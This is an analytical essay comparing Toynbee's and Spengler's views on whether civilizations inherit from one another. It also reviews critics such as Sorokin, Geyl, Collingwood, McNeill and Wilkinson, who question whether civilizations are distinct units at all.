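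The effect on the churches is more serious, because if Hindu society is a late phase of ancient India, and the Far Eastern society a late phase of ancient China, then Hinduism and Mahayana Buddhism no longer link one civilization to another. The same events, including the fall of the Han Empire, the nomad invasions and the arrival of a foreign religion, become episodes in a single Chinese history because the older civilization is no longer judged to have died.

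By 1961, six of the thirteen civilizations Toynbee classed as independent had parent civilizations. Three of the six, the Western, the Orthodox Christian and the Islamic, had formed through a church, and all three had the same two parents. Toynbee had first based his theory that new civilizations form through churches on four religions, from the Mediterranean to China. Now he based it on Christianity and Islam, with cases from one region and a span of a few centuries.

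Toynbee's later dates also remove the interregnum in three cases. In his original scheme, three hundred years separated the old society from the new. In the dates read off his 1961 chart, the two overlap by three hundred years instead. The Western civilization starts in about AD 400, while the Hellenic one ends in about 700. Greece begins in about 1400 BC, while the Aegean civilization lasts until about 1100 BC, and ancient India begins in about 1600 BC, while the Indus civilization lasts until about 1300 BC.

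## Spengler's case: cultures die and leave no heirs

By 1961, Toynbee had attributed two parent civilizations to the West. About forty years earlier, Spengler had argued that it had none, because a great culture's inner life dies with it. He knew that medieval monks copied Latin books and that German courts applied Roman law. In his view, the monks and courts were using old material for their own purposes, and historians who called this inheritance had confused the material with the life that produced it.

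### From Culture to Civilization

German writers distinguished *Kultur* from *Zivilisation* long before Spengler. Djuvara's *Civilization and Historical Patterns* (1975) traces the distinction to the linguist Wilhelm von Humboldt, who used "civilization" for a people's institutions and customs and "culture" for a higher refinement in its arts and sciences. Spengler turned the two levels into two periods, a society's creative centuries and the rigid stage that follows.

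Spengler (1926), in *The Decline of the West, Volume 1*, held that every Culture lasts about the same time, ideally a thousand years. A Culture starts when the people of a region come to share a new way of experiencing the world, which he called its soul. They express it first in religion, and later in cities, art, philosophy and science. Once they have done everything this soul makes possible, creative work stops. Money and big-city intellect replace custom, and politics ends in the rule of strong men, which he called Caesarism. He called two events "contemporary" if they come at the same stage of different Cultures, whatever their dates. By this reckoning, the sixth-century emperor Justinian is a contemporary of Charles V, who ruled in the sixteenth century.

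In *The Decline of the West, Volume 2*, Spengler (1928) argued that once a Civilization is complete, people go on living in its lands, often for thousands of years, but no longer have a history. He dated this point to about 1300 BC in Egypt and to the battle of Actium in 31 BC in the Greco-Roman world. In his view, wars after this point change only who rules. Sulla's defeat of the party of Marius in the 80s BC settled a conflict between different ideas of Rome, whereas Septimius Severus's defeat of Pescennius Niger nearly three centuries later settled only who would be emperor. Spengler compared the arrival of a new Germanic people in the Roman Empire to a change in the fauna.

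On these dates, the Greco-Roman Culture had been dead for about four hundred years when Toynbee's interregnum began in AD 375. The Franks could occupy its land and use its language, but Spengler thought its people no longer had anything living to hand on.

Spengler claimed that nothing important happened in the Roman Empire after Actium. Christianity's spread through the Empire seems to contradict this, but he assigned Christianity to a new Culture in the Near East. He held that any important event on the territory of a dead Civilization belongs to some other Culture. This makes his claim very hard to test, because he reassigned the events that would count against it.

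### A basic symbol for each Culture

Spengler held that the people of each Culture experience space in their own way, which he called the Culture's prime symbol, and that everything they make expresses it. For the Greeks and Romans the symbol was the bounded body, which a person can see whole and touch. For the Egyptians it was the path, and for the West it was infinite space. He called the Western soul "Faustian", after the scholar in Goethe's play whom nothing satisfies for long.

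Spengler also described a Culture that other historians had not recognised, which he called Arabian or "Magian", after the magi, the priests of ancient Persia. It began in the Near East around the time of Christ and included early Christianity, rabbinic Judaism, the later Persian religion, Byzantium and Islam. Its symbol was the cavern, an enclosed world in which light fights darkness. Magian people, he wrote, thought that each person has their own body and soul but that all share a single spirit that comes down from God. They therefore took truth to be whatever the community of believers agreed on, and thought that anyone who trusted private judgment had fallen under an evil power.

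| | Classical | Magian | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic symbol | The bounded body | The cavern | Infinite space |
| Main opposition | Matter and form | Light and darkness, spirit and soul | Force and mass |
| Time | The present | A fixed span from creation to the last day | Movement towards an endlessly distant goal |
| Number | Magnitude | The unknown quantity of algebra | Function |
| Law | Rulings by citizens for the case in hand | God's will, found through the agreement of believers | A book meant to settle every future case |

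### Borrowing as misunderstanding

Spengler's argument against inheritance starts with an objection to the word "influence". He denied that Buddhism moved from India to China, as historians write, because a religion cannot move. In his account, Chinese people with certain religious needs accepted part of the Indian store of images and made from it a religion that had meaning for them. Because people choose what they take from another culture, he thought, a historian has to explain why they wanted it.

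He then asked what people had chosen not to adopt. The Greeks lived among Egyptians, Babylonians, Hittites and Phoenicians and knew their buildings, cults and scripts, yet they built no pyramids or obelisks and did not write in hieroglyphs or cuneiform. The artists of the Renaissance, supposedly under the influence of antiquity, ignored the form of the Doric temple and the Greek treatment of colour, background and perspective. Historians who trace influences record what people accepted but overlook the many more things they refused.

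People give their own meaning to whatever they do accept from another culture. They can see a form that someone else made, but they cannot have the experience that led to it. "Connotations are not transferable", Spengler wrote, and he called borrowing an "art of deliberate misunderstanding". He thought someone should write the history of "the three Aristotles", the Greek, the Arabian and the Gothic, who in his opinion had not one thought in common. Christians used the word "grace" for over a thousand years, but for Augustine it was a substance that flows into a person from God, while for Calvin it acted on the person's will. Early church councils had authority because believers took their unanimous opinion for divine truth, but in the later Middle Ages Western Christians treated a council as a kind of parliament that could limit the pope.

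The point about refusals is a good one, and it applies to Toynbee too. We can learn little about how much the West owed to Rome from a list of things that survived into the Middle Ages unless we also know what was available and ignored. But even a few borrowings can matter. The Greeks refused cuneiform and hieroglyphs but took their alphabet from the Phoenicians, and they wrote their whole literature in it.

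### Number as magnitude and as function

Spengler chose mathematics as an example because it seems the least likely to vary between Cultures. If even the concept of number differs from one people to another, he reasoned, no other idea can pass between them unchanged.

For the Greeks, a number counted units or measured something. The diagonal of a square with side 1 did not fit this idea. Suppose its length were a fraction p/q in lowest terms. Then p² = 2q², so p is even and we can write p = 2r. That gives q² = 2r², so q is even too, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction was in lowest terms. A modern student concludes that √2 is an irrational number, but the Greeks concluded that the length had no number, and they handled such lengths by geometry, comparing one line with another. Spengler took this as evidence that Greek thought dealt only with bodies of definite size.

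In Western mathematics the central idea is the function, a rule that connects one variable quantity with another. The equation y = x² states a relation that holds for every value of x, rather than measuring a particular thing, and its curve has no end. In calculus, to find how fast y is changing, we increase x by a small amount h and divide the change in y by h, which gives 2x + h. As h shrinks towards zero, the result approaches 2x. At that limit there are no longer two magnitudes to compare, only a value that the ratio approaches. Spengler thought this way of thinking would have made no sense to a Greek. He placed Diophantus, who used a symbol for an unknown number, between Greek and Western mathematics, and counted him as Magian although he wrote in Greek at Alexandria.

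Greek and Western mathematics do differ, and historians who read Greek geometry as algebra in disguise miss the difference. But it does not follow, as Spengler concluded, that there is no single mathematics that the Greeks began and the West continued. In his *Geometry* of 1637, René Descartes showed how to describe curves by equations, which opened the way to the modern function. His main example was a problem about lines from the Greek mathematician Pappus. In the course of solving it, he changed the meaning of multiplication. Greek geometers multiplied two lengths and got an area, whereas Descartes chose a unit length so that the product could be another length.

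The proof about the diagonal is also hard to fit into Spengler's scheme. He wrote that no proposition of the Greek philosophers is true for us until we have adapted it to ourselves. Here we adapt the proof by writing its steps in letters and exponents, but each step still follows from the one before for the same reason as in antiquity. Perhaps the proof meant something else to a Greek, who saw in it a gap between number and length, but the reasoning passed to people of another Culture and remained valid.

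### Roman law in three Cultures

Spengler called Roman law the strongest example of a system that seems to have been passed down unchanged for two thousand years but meant something different in each of three Cultures.

Spengler described Roman law as a law of bodies. A person was a member of the citizen body. A slave had a body but was not a person, and a citizen who lost his citizenship as a punishment stopped being a person, though he went on living. The praetor, the magistrate in charge of the courts, was usually a landowner who had also been a soldier and an administrator. At the start of his year in office he issued an edict announcing the rules he meant to follow, which his successor could ignore. Praetors repeated the useful rules from year to year, so the law grew as a collection of rulings rather than a planned system. The emperor Hadrian fixed the text of the edict in about AD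 130, and Spengler saw in this the rigidity of a late Civilization. He called Roman law a "juristic statics", which dealt with the positions of persons and things much as Euclid dealt with figures.

Spengler argued that in the Near East after about AD 200, people used the same Latin texts for a different kind of law. Membership of a faith replaced citizenship of a city. A Roman had once been unable to legally marry a woman from Capua unless the two cities had an agreement on marriage. Now the couple's birthplaces hardly mattered, and the question was whether a Christian could marry a Jew or a heretic. Law came from God, according to the opening words of Justinian's Digest, a collection of excerpts from earlier jurists issued in 533. Judges searched the jurists for authoritative passages as believers searched scripture. A law of 426 named five jurists whom lawyers could cite and required judges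 to follow the majority, or Papinian if the five were evenly divided. Later scholars ridiculed this as counting heads. Spengler thought it made sense to people who believed that agreement revealed God's truth, and he compared it to the Islamic principle of consensus.

On Spengler's account, the West began its own legal history without Justinian, whose Digest survived there in one manuscript that came to light in about 1050. Scholars at Bologna then studied it as a written form of reason. Western lawyers wanted a book that would be valid for all time and decide every possible case in advance, which no praetor had wanted. Spengler thought they needed a law of functions, in which persons are centres of force and things are their aims and means. Cicero could not have imagined intellectual property, yet German lawyers still worked with the Roman idea of a thing as a physical object. When people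 began to steal electricity, the lawyers argued over whether it was an object, and in 1900 the legislature had to pass a special statute.

This is Spengler's most detailed case, and parts of it are persuasive. His reading of the law of 426 explains a rule that otherwise looks merely crude. His account of the middle stage is weaker. He counted Papinian and Ulpian as creators of Arabian law because, he said, they were Aramaeans, and Ulpian was proud of coming from Tyre. But a jurist's birthplace does not settle how he thought, and both men served as the emperor's chief minister and wrote in Latin for Roman courts.

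More seriously, the example counts against his conclusion. Spengler complained that the West adopted Roman law far too early, as a "ready-made vessel" for its own thought, and so became a slave to Roman concepts. He wrote that private law in his own day still rested on the economy of late antiquity. But if people always replaced the old meaning with their own, a borrowed law could not have constrained them for eight centuries. German lawyers could not fit electricity into their law because they had inherited the Roman meaning of "thing" along with the word.

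Spengler also supplied something close to a controlled comparison. At Merton in 1236, the English nobility refused to admit Roman rules, and English judges went on making law by precedent. In Germany, the Diet of Worms set up a high court on Italian lines in 1495, and its judges had to study law in Italy. Spengler himself says the two countries ended up with different legal systems and different kinds of lawyer. They belonged to the same Culture, so most of the difference must come from Germany accepting Roman law and England refusing it. Roman law therefore influenced Germany in the ordinary sense of the word, a sense Spengler had rejected.

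### Pseudomorphosis: a young Culture in an old mould

Spengler did have a theory of how an old Culture can harm a young one. He took its name, pseudomorphosis ("false form"), from mineralogy. Water gets into rock through cracks and washes out the crystals embedded there, leaving hollows. Later, molten material from a volcano fills the hollows and hardens. It cannot take its natural shape, so the resulting mineral has the structure of one kind of crystal and the outline of another. Spengler thought the same thing happens in history when an older, foreign Culture dominates a country so heavily that the young Culture born there has to express itself in the older one's forms.

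Spengler's main example is the Magian Culture. From about 300 BC, he wrote, a new religious feeling spread among the Aramaic-speaking peoples between Sinai and the Zagros mountains, just after Alexander the Great had conquered them. Greek influence was superficial at first, and the kingdom of Alexander's successors in Syria might have become a native state. Then Rome defeated Macedon at Pydna in 168 BC and began to absorb the region. The decisive event was Actium, where Octavian, the future Augustus, beat Mark Antony and Cleopatra. Spengler thought Antony "should" have won, because his victory would have freed the East to develop on its own.

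In the following two centuries, Eastern religions took on Greco-Roman forms. To a Greek or Roman, religion meant rites for a god at a particular place, and a person could take part in any number of them. An Eastern religion was a community with a creed, and its members belonged to no other. Under Roman rule, Persian religion became the cult of Mithras, and in the West Christianity became a cult of Jesus among other cults. Philosophers at Alexandria wrote down Eastern thought as Greek philosophy, and jurists at Beirut wrote down Eastern law as Roman law. From the second century, as Greco-Roman religion weakened, the process reversed, and the old pagan cults merged into something like an Eastern church, with saints, scriptures and missionaries. The emperor Julian, who tried to restore paganism in the 360s, championed this church. The Greco-Roman layer finally broke with the rise of Islam, which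 Spengler saw as the Magian counterpart of Puritanism.

Russia was his second example, and he thought it was happening in his own time. Russia's early period ran from the end of Tatar rule in 1480 to Peter the Great, who founded Petersburg in 1703 and forced Western forms on the country. Spengler compared Peter to Charlemagne, who he thought had tried to impose a foreign Moorish and Byzantine spirit on the young West. Toynbee instead treated Charlemagne's empire as the first state of a society descended from Rome.

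Russians who felt that the mould was foreign hated it, and a popular legend made Peter the Antichrist. Spengler used Tolstoy and Dostoevsky to represent the two sides of the conflict. In his view, Tolstoy attacked Western society, but as a Western social reformer would, and so became the father of Bolshevism. Dostoevsky had no interest in improving society, because he lived in a religious world beyond it. Spengler saw Bolshevism as the last product of Peter's reforms and predicted that the Russian people would throw it off. He wrote that the next thousand years would belong to Dostoevsky's Christianity.

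The Soviet state did end in 1991, but the government that followed adopted an elected presidency and a market economy, both Western forms. A defender of Spengler can say that seventy years is a short time in the life of a Culture. The prediction then could not be refuted until about the year 3000, so we can learn little from it now.

Pseudomorphosis is a useful description of one kind of contact. New groups often have to speak in the terms of whoever dominates them, and a historian who reads only the Greek and Latin sources may mistake an Eastern movement for a late product of Greece. Spengler was right to complain that scholars had split the ancient Near East among departments of Greek, Hebrew and Iranian. But the theory fits badly with his account of borrowing. He praised the unconscious wisdom with which a young Culture chooses what it needs and ignores the rest, and then described two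 young Cultures that had no such choice. He would reply that the mould affects only how people express themselves, not their inner feeling. To test this, we would need some way of knowing the feeling apart from its expression.

### Does a new meaning rule out descent?

By Spengler's very strict test, a later Culture inherits something only if its people understand it exactly as its makers did. Few things would pass this test even within a single Culture. Calvin disagreed with earlier medieval scholars about Augustine, though they belonged to the same Culture. Thirteenth-century English parliaments met mainly to give the king money and advice, yet we still regard the modern Parliament as their descendant.

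Descent normally involves change. French comes from Latin, although most French speakers could not understand a sentence of Cicero. Spengler himself compared stages of different Cultures using the biologists' term "homology", which describes organs that correspond in structure whatever their use, such as a fish's swim bladder and a land animal's lung. Since Darwin, biologists have explained such correspondences by common ancestry, so they expect to find old structures put to new uses among related species.

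A better test is to ask what would have been different without the older material. Spengler himself wrote that if the people of the early West had known Egypt, they would hardly have noticed Rome, and the language of their Culture would have developed differently. This is a large concession, because it makes the form of Western thought depend on which dead civilization happened to be nearby. He could still insist that the soul underneath would have been the same, but anyone who thinks a culture consists largely of its forms, including its laws, words and rituals, will see no reason to separate the soul from them.

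Spengler's argument does limit what an heir can claim. A society that uses Roman words and buildings may have very little in common with Rome, and its belief that it is Rome's heir doesn't show how much of Rome it has understood. Toynbee's idea of affiliation is compatible with this, because he thinks a successor grows out of a revolt against its parent.

### Can anyone check the basic symbols?

According to *Key Thinkers of the Radical Right*, a small inheritance allowed Spengler to leave teaching in 1911, and he then spent almost seven years on the book. Many specialists criticized it. Charles Francis Atkinson, who translated Spengler into English, reported that a German survey of the controversy listed about four hundred critics, and that the journal *Logos* gave a whole issue to correcting Spengler's errors. Spengler revised many details in the second edition but changed nothing essential.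 Atkinson thought such critics had focused on details and missed the larger argument. He preferred the response of the ancient historian Eduard Meyer, who rejected important parts of Spengler's account of the Magian Culture but accepted the basic idea that cultures develop in parallel, as organisms do. Djuvara describes historians' opposition to Spengler's theses as "almost unanimous", though he also thinks Spengler still dominates the field.

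Atkinson had a point, since a theory this large can hold up despite many wrong dates. But Spengler gave readers little help in working out what evidence would count against a basic symbol. He called his method "intuitive and depictive" and said that his idea was true for him and for the leading minds of the coming age.

Some Greco-Roman thinkers argued for infinite space, which counts against Spengler's claim that their Culture thought only in bounded bodies. The Roman poet Lucretius, following Epicurus, asked what would happen if someone stood at the edge of the universe and threw a spear. Either it flies on or something stops it, and in both cases there is more beyond the edge. Democritus, whose atoms Spengler compared to the persons and things of Roman law, also taught that atoms move in an infinite void. A defender of Spengler can reply that most Greeks rejected this view and thought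 of a void as an absence rather than a space. That may be right, but then Spengler's symbol of the bounded body describes a majority opinion, and some Greeks thought otherwise without belonging to another Culture.

Western law provides another test of Spengler's theory. He wrote that Western lawyers tried from the first to bring the whole law into one general code, because their Culture always reaches into the future. He also wrote that English law had the purest Germanic spirit of all and had never needed a great effort at codification. On his theory, English law should show the tendency to codify most strongly, but it hardly shows it at all. He pointed out that an English judge, unlike a Roman praetor, declares rules that hold for later cases. On this reading, both a code and the lack of one express infinite space, and it is hard to think of a legal system that would not.

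Spengler's idea of pseudomorphosis makes his theory even harder to test. When a work looked Greco-Roman but did not fit the Greco-Roman symbol, he could call its form a false mould around Magian content. He did this with Augustine, who wrote in Latin and has shaped Western theology ever since. Spengler may be right about some of these cases, but he gives no rule for telling a false form from a mistake in the theory.

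The symbols are probably best taken as summaries of a style. They help a reader notice what Greek sculpture and Greek geometry have in common, and can lead to good questions. They cannot show that each culture's inner life is closed to the others.

### Whether the living can understand the dead

Many critics have thought that Spengler refuted himself. If an impassable gulf separates people of different Cultures, a German of 1918 could not know how a Roman felt about a slave or an Arab about the sky. Spengler mocked scholars who dropped the odd parts of Greek philosophy, such as the hollow spheres of Aristotle's universe, as if they knew better than the Greeks what the Greeks had meant. But he also told his readers what the Greeks had meant, often more confidently than the Greeks themselves had.

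He saw the difficulty and allowed an exception that covers himself, his readers and most of his book's purpose. He left out of the argument a few "intensely historical" people who, he wrote, have a rare and very modern gift for putting themselves in another's place. He also thought that the West as a whole could see meaning in remote events that had escaped the people who lived through them, and that Westerners were learning from other Cultures what lay ahead for their own.

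Spengler even recommended that lawyers study Roman law as part of their training. He wanted students to see how a law can grow out of the practical life of its time, not to take principles from Roman law. Students who learn this have received something from Rome, though it concerns the spirit of its law rather than the wording.

A defender of Spengler can still save part of his argument, because understanding a culture is different from continuing it. An Egyptologist who fully grasped the worship of Osiris would not make modern Europe an heir of Egypt. The objection therefore refutes the claim that Cultures cannot understand one another, but it does not prove that one inherits from another. However, Spengler denied inheritance mainly because he thought meanings could not cross from one Culture to another. If some can, historians have to settle case by case whether a particular meaning did.

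### Toynbee's reply on the fixed lifespan

Toynbee answered Spengler in "Deterministic Solutions", a chapter of the *Study* on theories that make decline inevitable. He argued that a society is the common ground on which many individuals act, not an organism. Their actions make its history and decide how long it lasts, and nobody can predict how many such people there will be or what they will do. He compared giving every society the same lifespan to ruling that every play must have the same number of acts.

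Toynbee also rejected the related idea that people in a declining society are born with weaker abilities. He thought they were as able as their ancestors but that the breakdown of their society left them little room to use their abilities. He accepted that some things in history repeat, and compared this to a wheel turning on its axle while the vehicle moves forward.

A defender of Spengler has three fair answers. First, societies might have typical lifespans even if they are not organisms. An insurer can predict roughly how many people of a given age will die next year without knowing their individual choices, and societies might be predictable in the same way. Toynbee's argument shows that societies need not have a fixed span, but only evidence can show whether they do. Second, societies that last for several thousand years, as Egypt did, are no objection, because Spengler's thousand years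 cover only the creative period. A dead Civilization may stand for a long time, like a dead tree. Third, Toynbee was not well placed to object to regular timetables, because his own scheme had three-hundred-year gaps and he wrote a chapter on "the rhythm of disintegration".

The evidence is thin. Spengler counted eight great Cultures, but the West had not finished its course, and he admitted that the Spanish had destroyed the Mexican Culture in its prime. That leaves six complete cases, and the length of each depends on when the historian decides that creative life began and ended. Spengler dated the Greco-Roman Culture from about 1100 BC to Actium, a little under 1,100 years. Toynbee put its breakdown at 431 BC, and a historian who admires the Roman jurists or the architecture of the Empire could put it much later.

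Some of Spengler's parallels are also too neat. He matched the early period of Russia, from 1480 to 1689, with that of the Franks, from 481 to 687. The two periods begin 999 years apart and end 1,002 years apart. As with Toynbee's interregna, we should suspect that Spengler chose the dates to fit the pattern.

Djuvara, who shares Spengler's interest in historical patterns, thinks Spengler's great mistake was to predict the future from them. Spengler's own cases are a reason for caution. He held that a Culture's course is fixed from within, but in his account the Spanish cut one Culture short, Peter the Great pushed another into a history for which it was not ready, and the naval battle of Actium, which could have gone the other way, forced a third into foreign forms for centuries.

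## The case against treating civilizations as units

Toynbee and Spengler disagreed about whether one civilization can inherit from another, but both assumed that civilizations are separate things with beginnings and ends. Toynbee's critics questioned that assumption soon after his first volumes appeared. Their reasons differed, and answering one objection often does not answer the others.

### Whether the parts belong together

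Pitirim Sorokin, a Russian-born sociologist at Harvard, reviewed the *Study* in 1940. He thought highly of Toynbee's work but rejected its premise, which he took to be that each civilization is a "unified system whose parts are connected to each other by causal and meaningful ties", a phrase that *Sorokin and Civilization* quotes from a book Sorokin published in 1950. He denied that any culture, however small, is such a system.

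Sorokin distinguished systems, whose parts depend on one another, from what he called congeries, collections of things that merely exist in the same place. For example, the statement that two times two is four belongs to the multiplication table, the table to arithmetic, arithmetic to mathematics, and mathematics to science as a whole. P2P Foundation's *Sorokin's Three Sociocultural Supersystems* gives this example and his list of the largest systems, which include language, religion, law and the fine arts. The people of one region live with many systems, some of which have little to do with each other, and with many customs and objects that belong to no system.

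If Sorokin is right, a civilization cannot be born or die, because it was never a single thing. Its parts start and stop at different times. The emperor Theodosius banned the worship of the old gods in the 390s, Odoacer deposed the last emperor in Italy in 476, and people in the West never stopped writing Latin. It is hard to say which of these should settle whether the Greco-Roman world had died. Toynbee himself accepted that a civilization's religion could change while its art or politics stayed the same. That does not fit well with the idea that all its parts depend on one another.

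Matthew Melko, who wrote *The Nature of Civilizations* (1969), did not think a civilization had to be completely unified. His definition, which P2P Foundation's *Civilization* reproduces, requires only "a degree of autonomy and internal integration". The American historian Carroll Quigley, in *The Evolution of Civilizations* (1961), suggested recognising this by whether the members of a society deal more with one another than with outsiders. Canadians do not form a society in this sense, because nobody can describe Canada without words such as "Christian", "parliament" and "railroads", which refer to things that began elsewhere. Canada belongs to a larger society, Western civilization.

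Sorokin also believed in very large systems. He thought that a few basic views of reality had dominated Greek, Roman and Western life in turn. But he denied that the borders of these systems match those of Toynbee's civilizations.

A collapse gives good evidence of how closely the parts of a civilization depend on one another. When Roman troops left Britain in about 410, coins stopped arriving to pay them. Within a generation or two, people had largely stopped using money, buying mass-produced pottery and living in towns. These things clearly depended on one another and on the Roman state. Christianity did not depend on them in the same way, since it survived in western Britain and spread in Ireland, which the Romans never ruled. So the state and the economy can form one system while a religion in the same territory belongs to another. This supports Sorokin's objection to the idea that a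 whole civilization can die, but it is compatible with collapse, which only requires that many things fail together.

### Choosing cases to fit the pattern

The Dutch historian Pieter Geyl admired what he called Toynbee's "miraculous learning" but thought he used it badly. According to Geyl, Toynbee picked out facts that fitted his laws and passed over those that did not, instead of deriving the laws from history. A reader who sees only the examples that fit cannot tell how many counterexamples there were.

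Hugh Trevor-Roper, an Oxford historian, ridiculed Toynbee in a 1957 essay. In The New York Review of Books in 1989, he argued that Toynbee turned to China and India only after he had settled on a pattern taken from Greek and Roman history, and that even William McNeill, Toynbee's sympathetic biographer, admitted this. The dates support his claim. Kumar (2014) points out in *The Return of Civilization—and of Arnold Toynbee?* that Toynbee described Greek history as a tragedy in three acts in a lecture at Oxford in May 1920. The last act was the Roman Empire, which delayed the end of the old civilization while the Christian Church, a "rival civilization of the proletariat", grew up inside it. The lecture contained most of the theory of affiliation, fourteen years before the first volumes of the *Study* came out.

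The choice of Greece and Rome as the model matters because they may be unusual. Quigley, who compared civilizations himself, called their pattern "not completely typical" and noted that writers disagreed about whether to count the Greeks and the Romans as one case or two.

Toynbee also interpreted awkward cases in ways that protected his theory. Spanish conquerors destroyed the civilizations of Central America by force, apparently from outside. According to *Toynbee and Super-History* (1955), Toynbee inferred that these societies had deserved their fate, despite evidence to the contrary. Trevor-Roper described something similar in how Toynbee treated his own time. Toynbee expected the West to end in a universal state. By Trevor-Roper's account, he looked for it in Hitler's Germany at the end of the 1930s and in the United States after the war. Trevor-Roper was hostile to Toynbee, and his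 explanation of Toynbee's motives may be unfair. But if Toynbee could propose two such different candidates within about ten years, his theory gave him no reliable way to recognise a universal state before he knew the outcome.

In a radio debate with Geyl in 1948, Toynbee replied that every historian works with some pattern and does better to state it openly. Quigley made the same argument at more length. He argued that the facts of the past are infinite, so anyone who writes history must select among them, and a historian who denies having a principle of selection still uses one, but others can't examine it.

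This is true, but Geyl objected to Toynbee testing his hypothesis on cases he had picked and divided up himself, not to his having one. To avoid this, a historian would have to decide what counts as a civilization, a collapse and a church before looking at what happened, and then report every case. Stone (1954), in *Historical Consequences and Happy Families*, remarked that since Toynbee claimed to be an empirical historian, he should be judged as one. Yet the volumes Toynbee published that year did not mention Geyl, and they reprinted unchanged the table of universal states that Geyl had criticised.

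In 1961 Toynbee conceded much of this, and his defenders now concede more. Kumar calls the framework "Procrustean" and says that the links between parent and child civilizations often seem "too ingenious to be convincing". Geyl's argument therefore largely succeeds against a general law of affiliation. It does not affect the claim that the medieval West descended from Rome, because that claim depends on evidence about the particular case, not on a general law.

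### When a change counts as a death

In *The Idea of History*, published posthumously in 1946, R. G. Collingwood, a philosopher and historian of Roman Britain, objected to the logic of Toynbee's early volumes. Over several centuries, the people of the Greco-Roman world could have given more weight to some parts of their life, let others fade, invented some things and borrowed others, until their way of life became that of medieval Christendom. Toynbee could not describe the fall of Rome this way because he told civilizations apart by their characteristics, so a civilization that lost its characteristics had to have been replaced by another. His conclusion that one civilization died and another was born followed from this definition, regardless of what happened around the year 500.

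Collingwood thought the mistake came from treating a civilization like a stone, which has a surface and other things outside it. He thought historical life is more like a mind, which develops by taking in what surrounds it. When a Roman senator studied Greek philosophy, Greek thought became part of his own, and the same happens when a modern reader follows one of Plato's arguments and sees why it works. On this view, which is almost exactly the opposite of Spengler's, the Greeks are in some sense still present in the thinking of people who study them.

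The Eastern Roman Empire illustrates Collingwood's point better than the West does. Emperors ruled from Constantinople until 1453, and their subjects went on calling themselves Romans. The official language changed from Latin to Greek, and the state lost Syria, Egypt and much else. Toynbee held that one civilization had ended and a new one, the Orthodox Christian, had begun in the same city under the same line of emperors. It seems more natural to say that one society changed a great deal.

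Toynbee did accept this kind of description in other cases. When he revised his list of civilizations, he counted later China as a phase of ancient Chinese civilization, despite the upheavals in between. He never gave a rule that explains why similar upheavals ended Greco-Roman civilization but not China's.

The extent of the collapse could supply such a rule. There is some reason to speak of an end where government, towns, literacy and population all shrink sharply and stay low for generations, and less where they mostly recover. By this standard, the case for an end is stronger in the western provinces than in Constantinople. This meets Collingwood's objection by making the answer a matter of degree that evidence can settle, but it requires giving up the idea that a civilization is defined by a certain set of characteristics.

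### One connected history

Unlike Toynbee, McNeill argued in his best-known book, *The Rise of the West* (1963), that people change their societies mainly because they meet strangers with skills they lack. In his account, the Middle East, India, China and Europe were the main centres of civilization for about two thousand years from around 500 BC. None could dominate the rest, and each kept learning from the others. McNeill still used the word "civilization", but in an essay twenty-five years later he decided that he had paid too little attention to the larger system that connected civilizations.

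The objection is especially awkward for Toynbee because of how he chose his unit. He rejected England as a unit because nobody can explain its conversion to Christianity without looking at Rome, but nobody can explain Rome's conversion without looking at Syria. If he had applied this test consistently, he would have had to reject the Greco-Roman world too and choose a larger unit.

Toynbee knew that his civilizations were not isolated from one another. Ian Hall's *Clashing Civilizations*, in E-International Relations, shows that Toynbee distinguished contacts "in space", between living civilizations, from contacts "in time", when people draw on a dead one, and that he found only a couple of civilizations that had developed in relative isolation. Toynbee also thought that a society seldom accepts a foreign culture whole. It takes the strands separately, so Turkey could adopt Western technology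 without Western religion. He also argued against a single world history. According to VoegelinView's *Toynbee's History*, he objected that Western historians had built a story in which all earlier peoples lead up to the West.

That last argument works against a story of progress towards the West, but it has less force against McNeill, whose history has several centres and no fixed destination. The more contact between civilizations Toynbee acknowledged, the less reason he had to treat each one as intelligible on its own.

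David Wilkinson, an American political scientist, drew the conclusion that Toynbee avoided. From about seventy candidates, he kept the fourteen that had cities and formed a closed political and military world. The members of such a world could fight, ally with and rule one another, and had little need to reckon with outsiders. The largest, which he called "Central civilization", began in the second millennium BC, when wars and alliances in Syria joined the Egyptian and Mesopotamian states into one system. It later absorbed its neighbours.

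Rome shows how Wilkinson's test works. The Romans fought Carthage for the western Mediterranean, conquered Macedon and the Greek kingdoms, and then fought the rulers of Persia on and off for nearly seven centuries. Germanic peoples raided the empire, served in its armies and made treaties with its emperors. By Wilkinson's rule, all these peoples belong to the same civilization, including the Persians, whose language, religion and law were unlike Rome's. The Chinese do not, because the Romans bought their silk but faced no military threat from them.

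These relations show no clear break around 476. The emperor Justinian's generals reconquered Italy between 535 and 554. Constantinople and Persia fought their last war from 602 to 628, and Arab armies then took Persia, Syria, Egypt, North Africa and most of Spain. Charlemagne fought Muslim rulers in Spain, quarrelled with Constantinople about his title and exchanged embassies with the caliph in Baghdad. On this view, only the government of one region fell in 476.

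Wilkinson's scheme therefore excludes affiliation as Toynbee described it. In 1961 Toynbee assigned parents to six civilizations. Wilkinson treats five of them, the Western, Orthodox Christian, Islamic, Syriac and Hellenic, as regions or phases of Central civilization. He merges the sixth, ancient India, with the Indus cities that came before it.

Wilkinson's test has the advantage that other historians can check its results, but they must still judge how much contact is enough. Alexander invaded India in 326 BC and Greek kings later ruled parts of it for generations, yet Wilkinson keeps India separate in that period. More importantly, whether two peoples fought is a poor guide to what one learned from the other. Wilkinson counts early Christian Ireland, together with Scandinavia, as a separate civilization. But Irish monks wrote in Latin and founded monasteries in France and Italy, so people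 from outside his Central civilization helped to keep Greco-Roman learning alive inside it.

### Blurred edges

Many scholars who treat civilizations as units reply that a thing can be real without having a sharp border. Melko admitted that there are marginal cases but thought the main ones could still be accepted. The anthropologist Philip Bagby, in *Culture and History* (1958), separated major civilizations from secondary ones that depend on a larger neighbour, which removes many doubtful cases from the main count. The political scientist Samuel Huntington, who revived the subject in the 1990s with his theory of a clash of civilizations, wrote that the lines between them are "seldom sharp" but "real".

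Quigley likened the Near East and the Far East to a mass of quartz with crystals sticking out in several directions. Observers may disagree about how many crystals there are, or which one a piece in the middle belongs to, but they can study the clear ones. He wrote that neighbours in Palestine in the thirteenth century BC might have belonged to Hittite, Egyptian, Canaanite or Mesopotamian civilization, and that it does not matter which. He also drew a comparison with a rainbow, in which people variously count three, six or seven colours and any line between two of them could as well go somewhere else.

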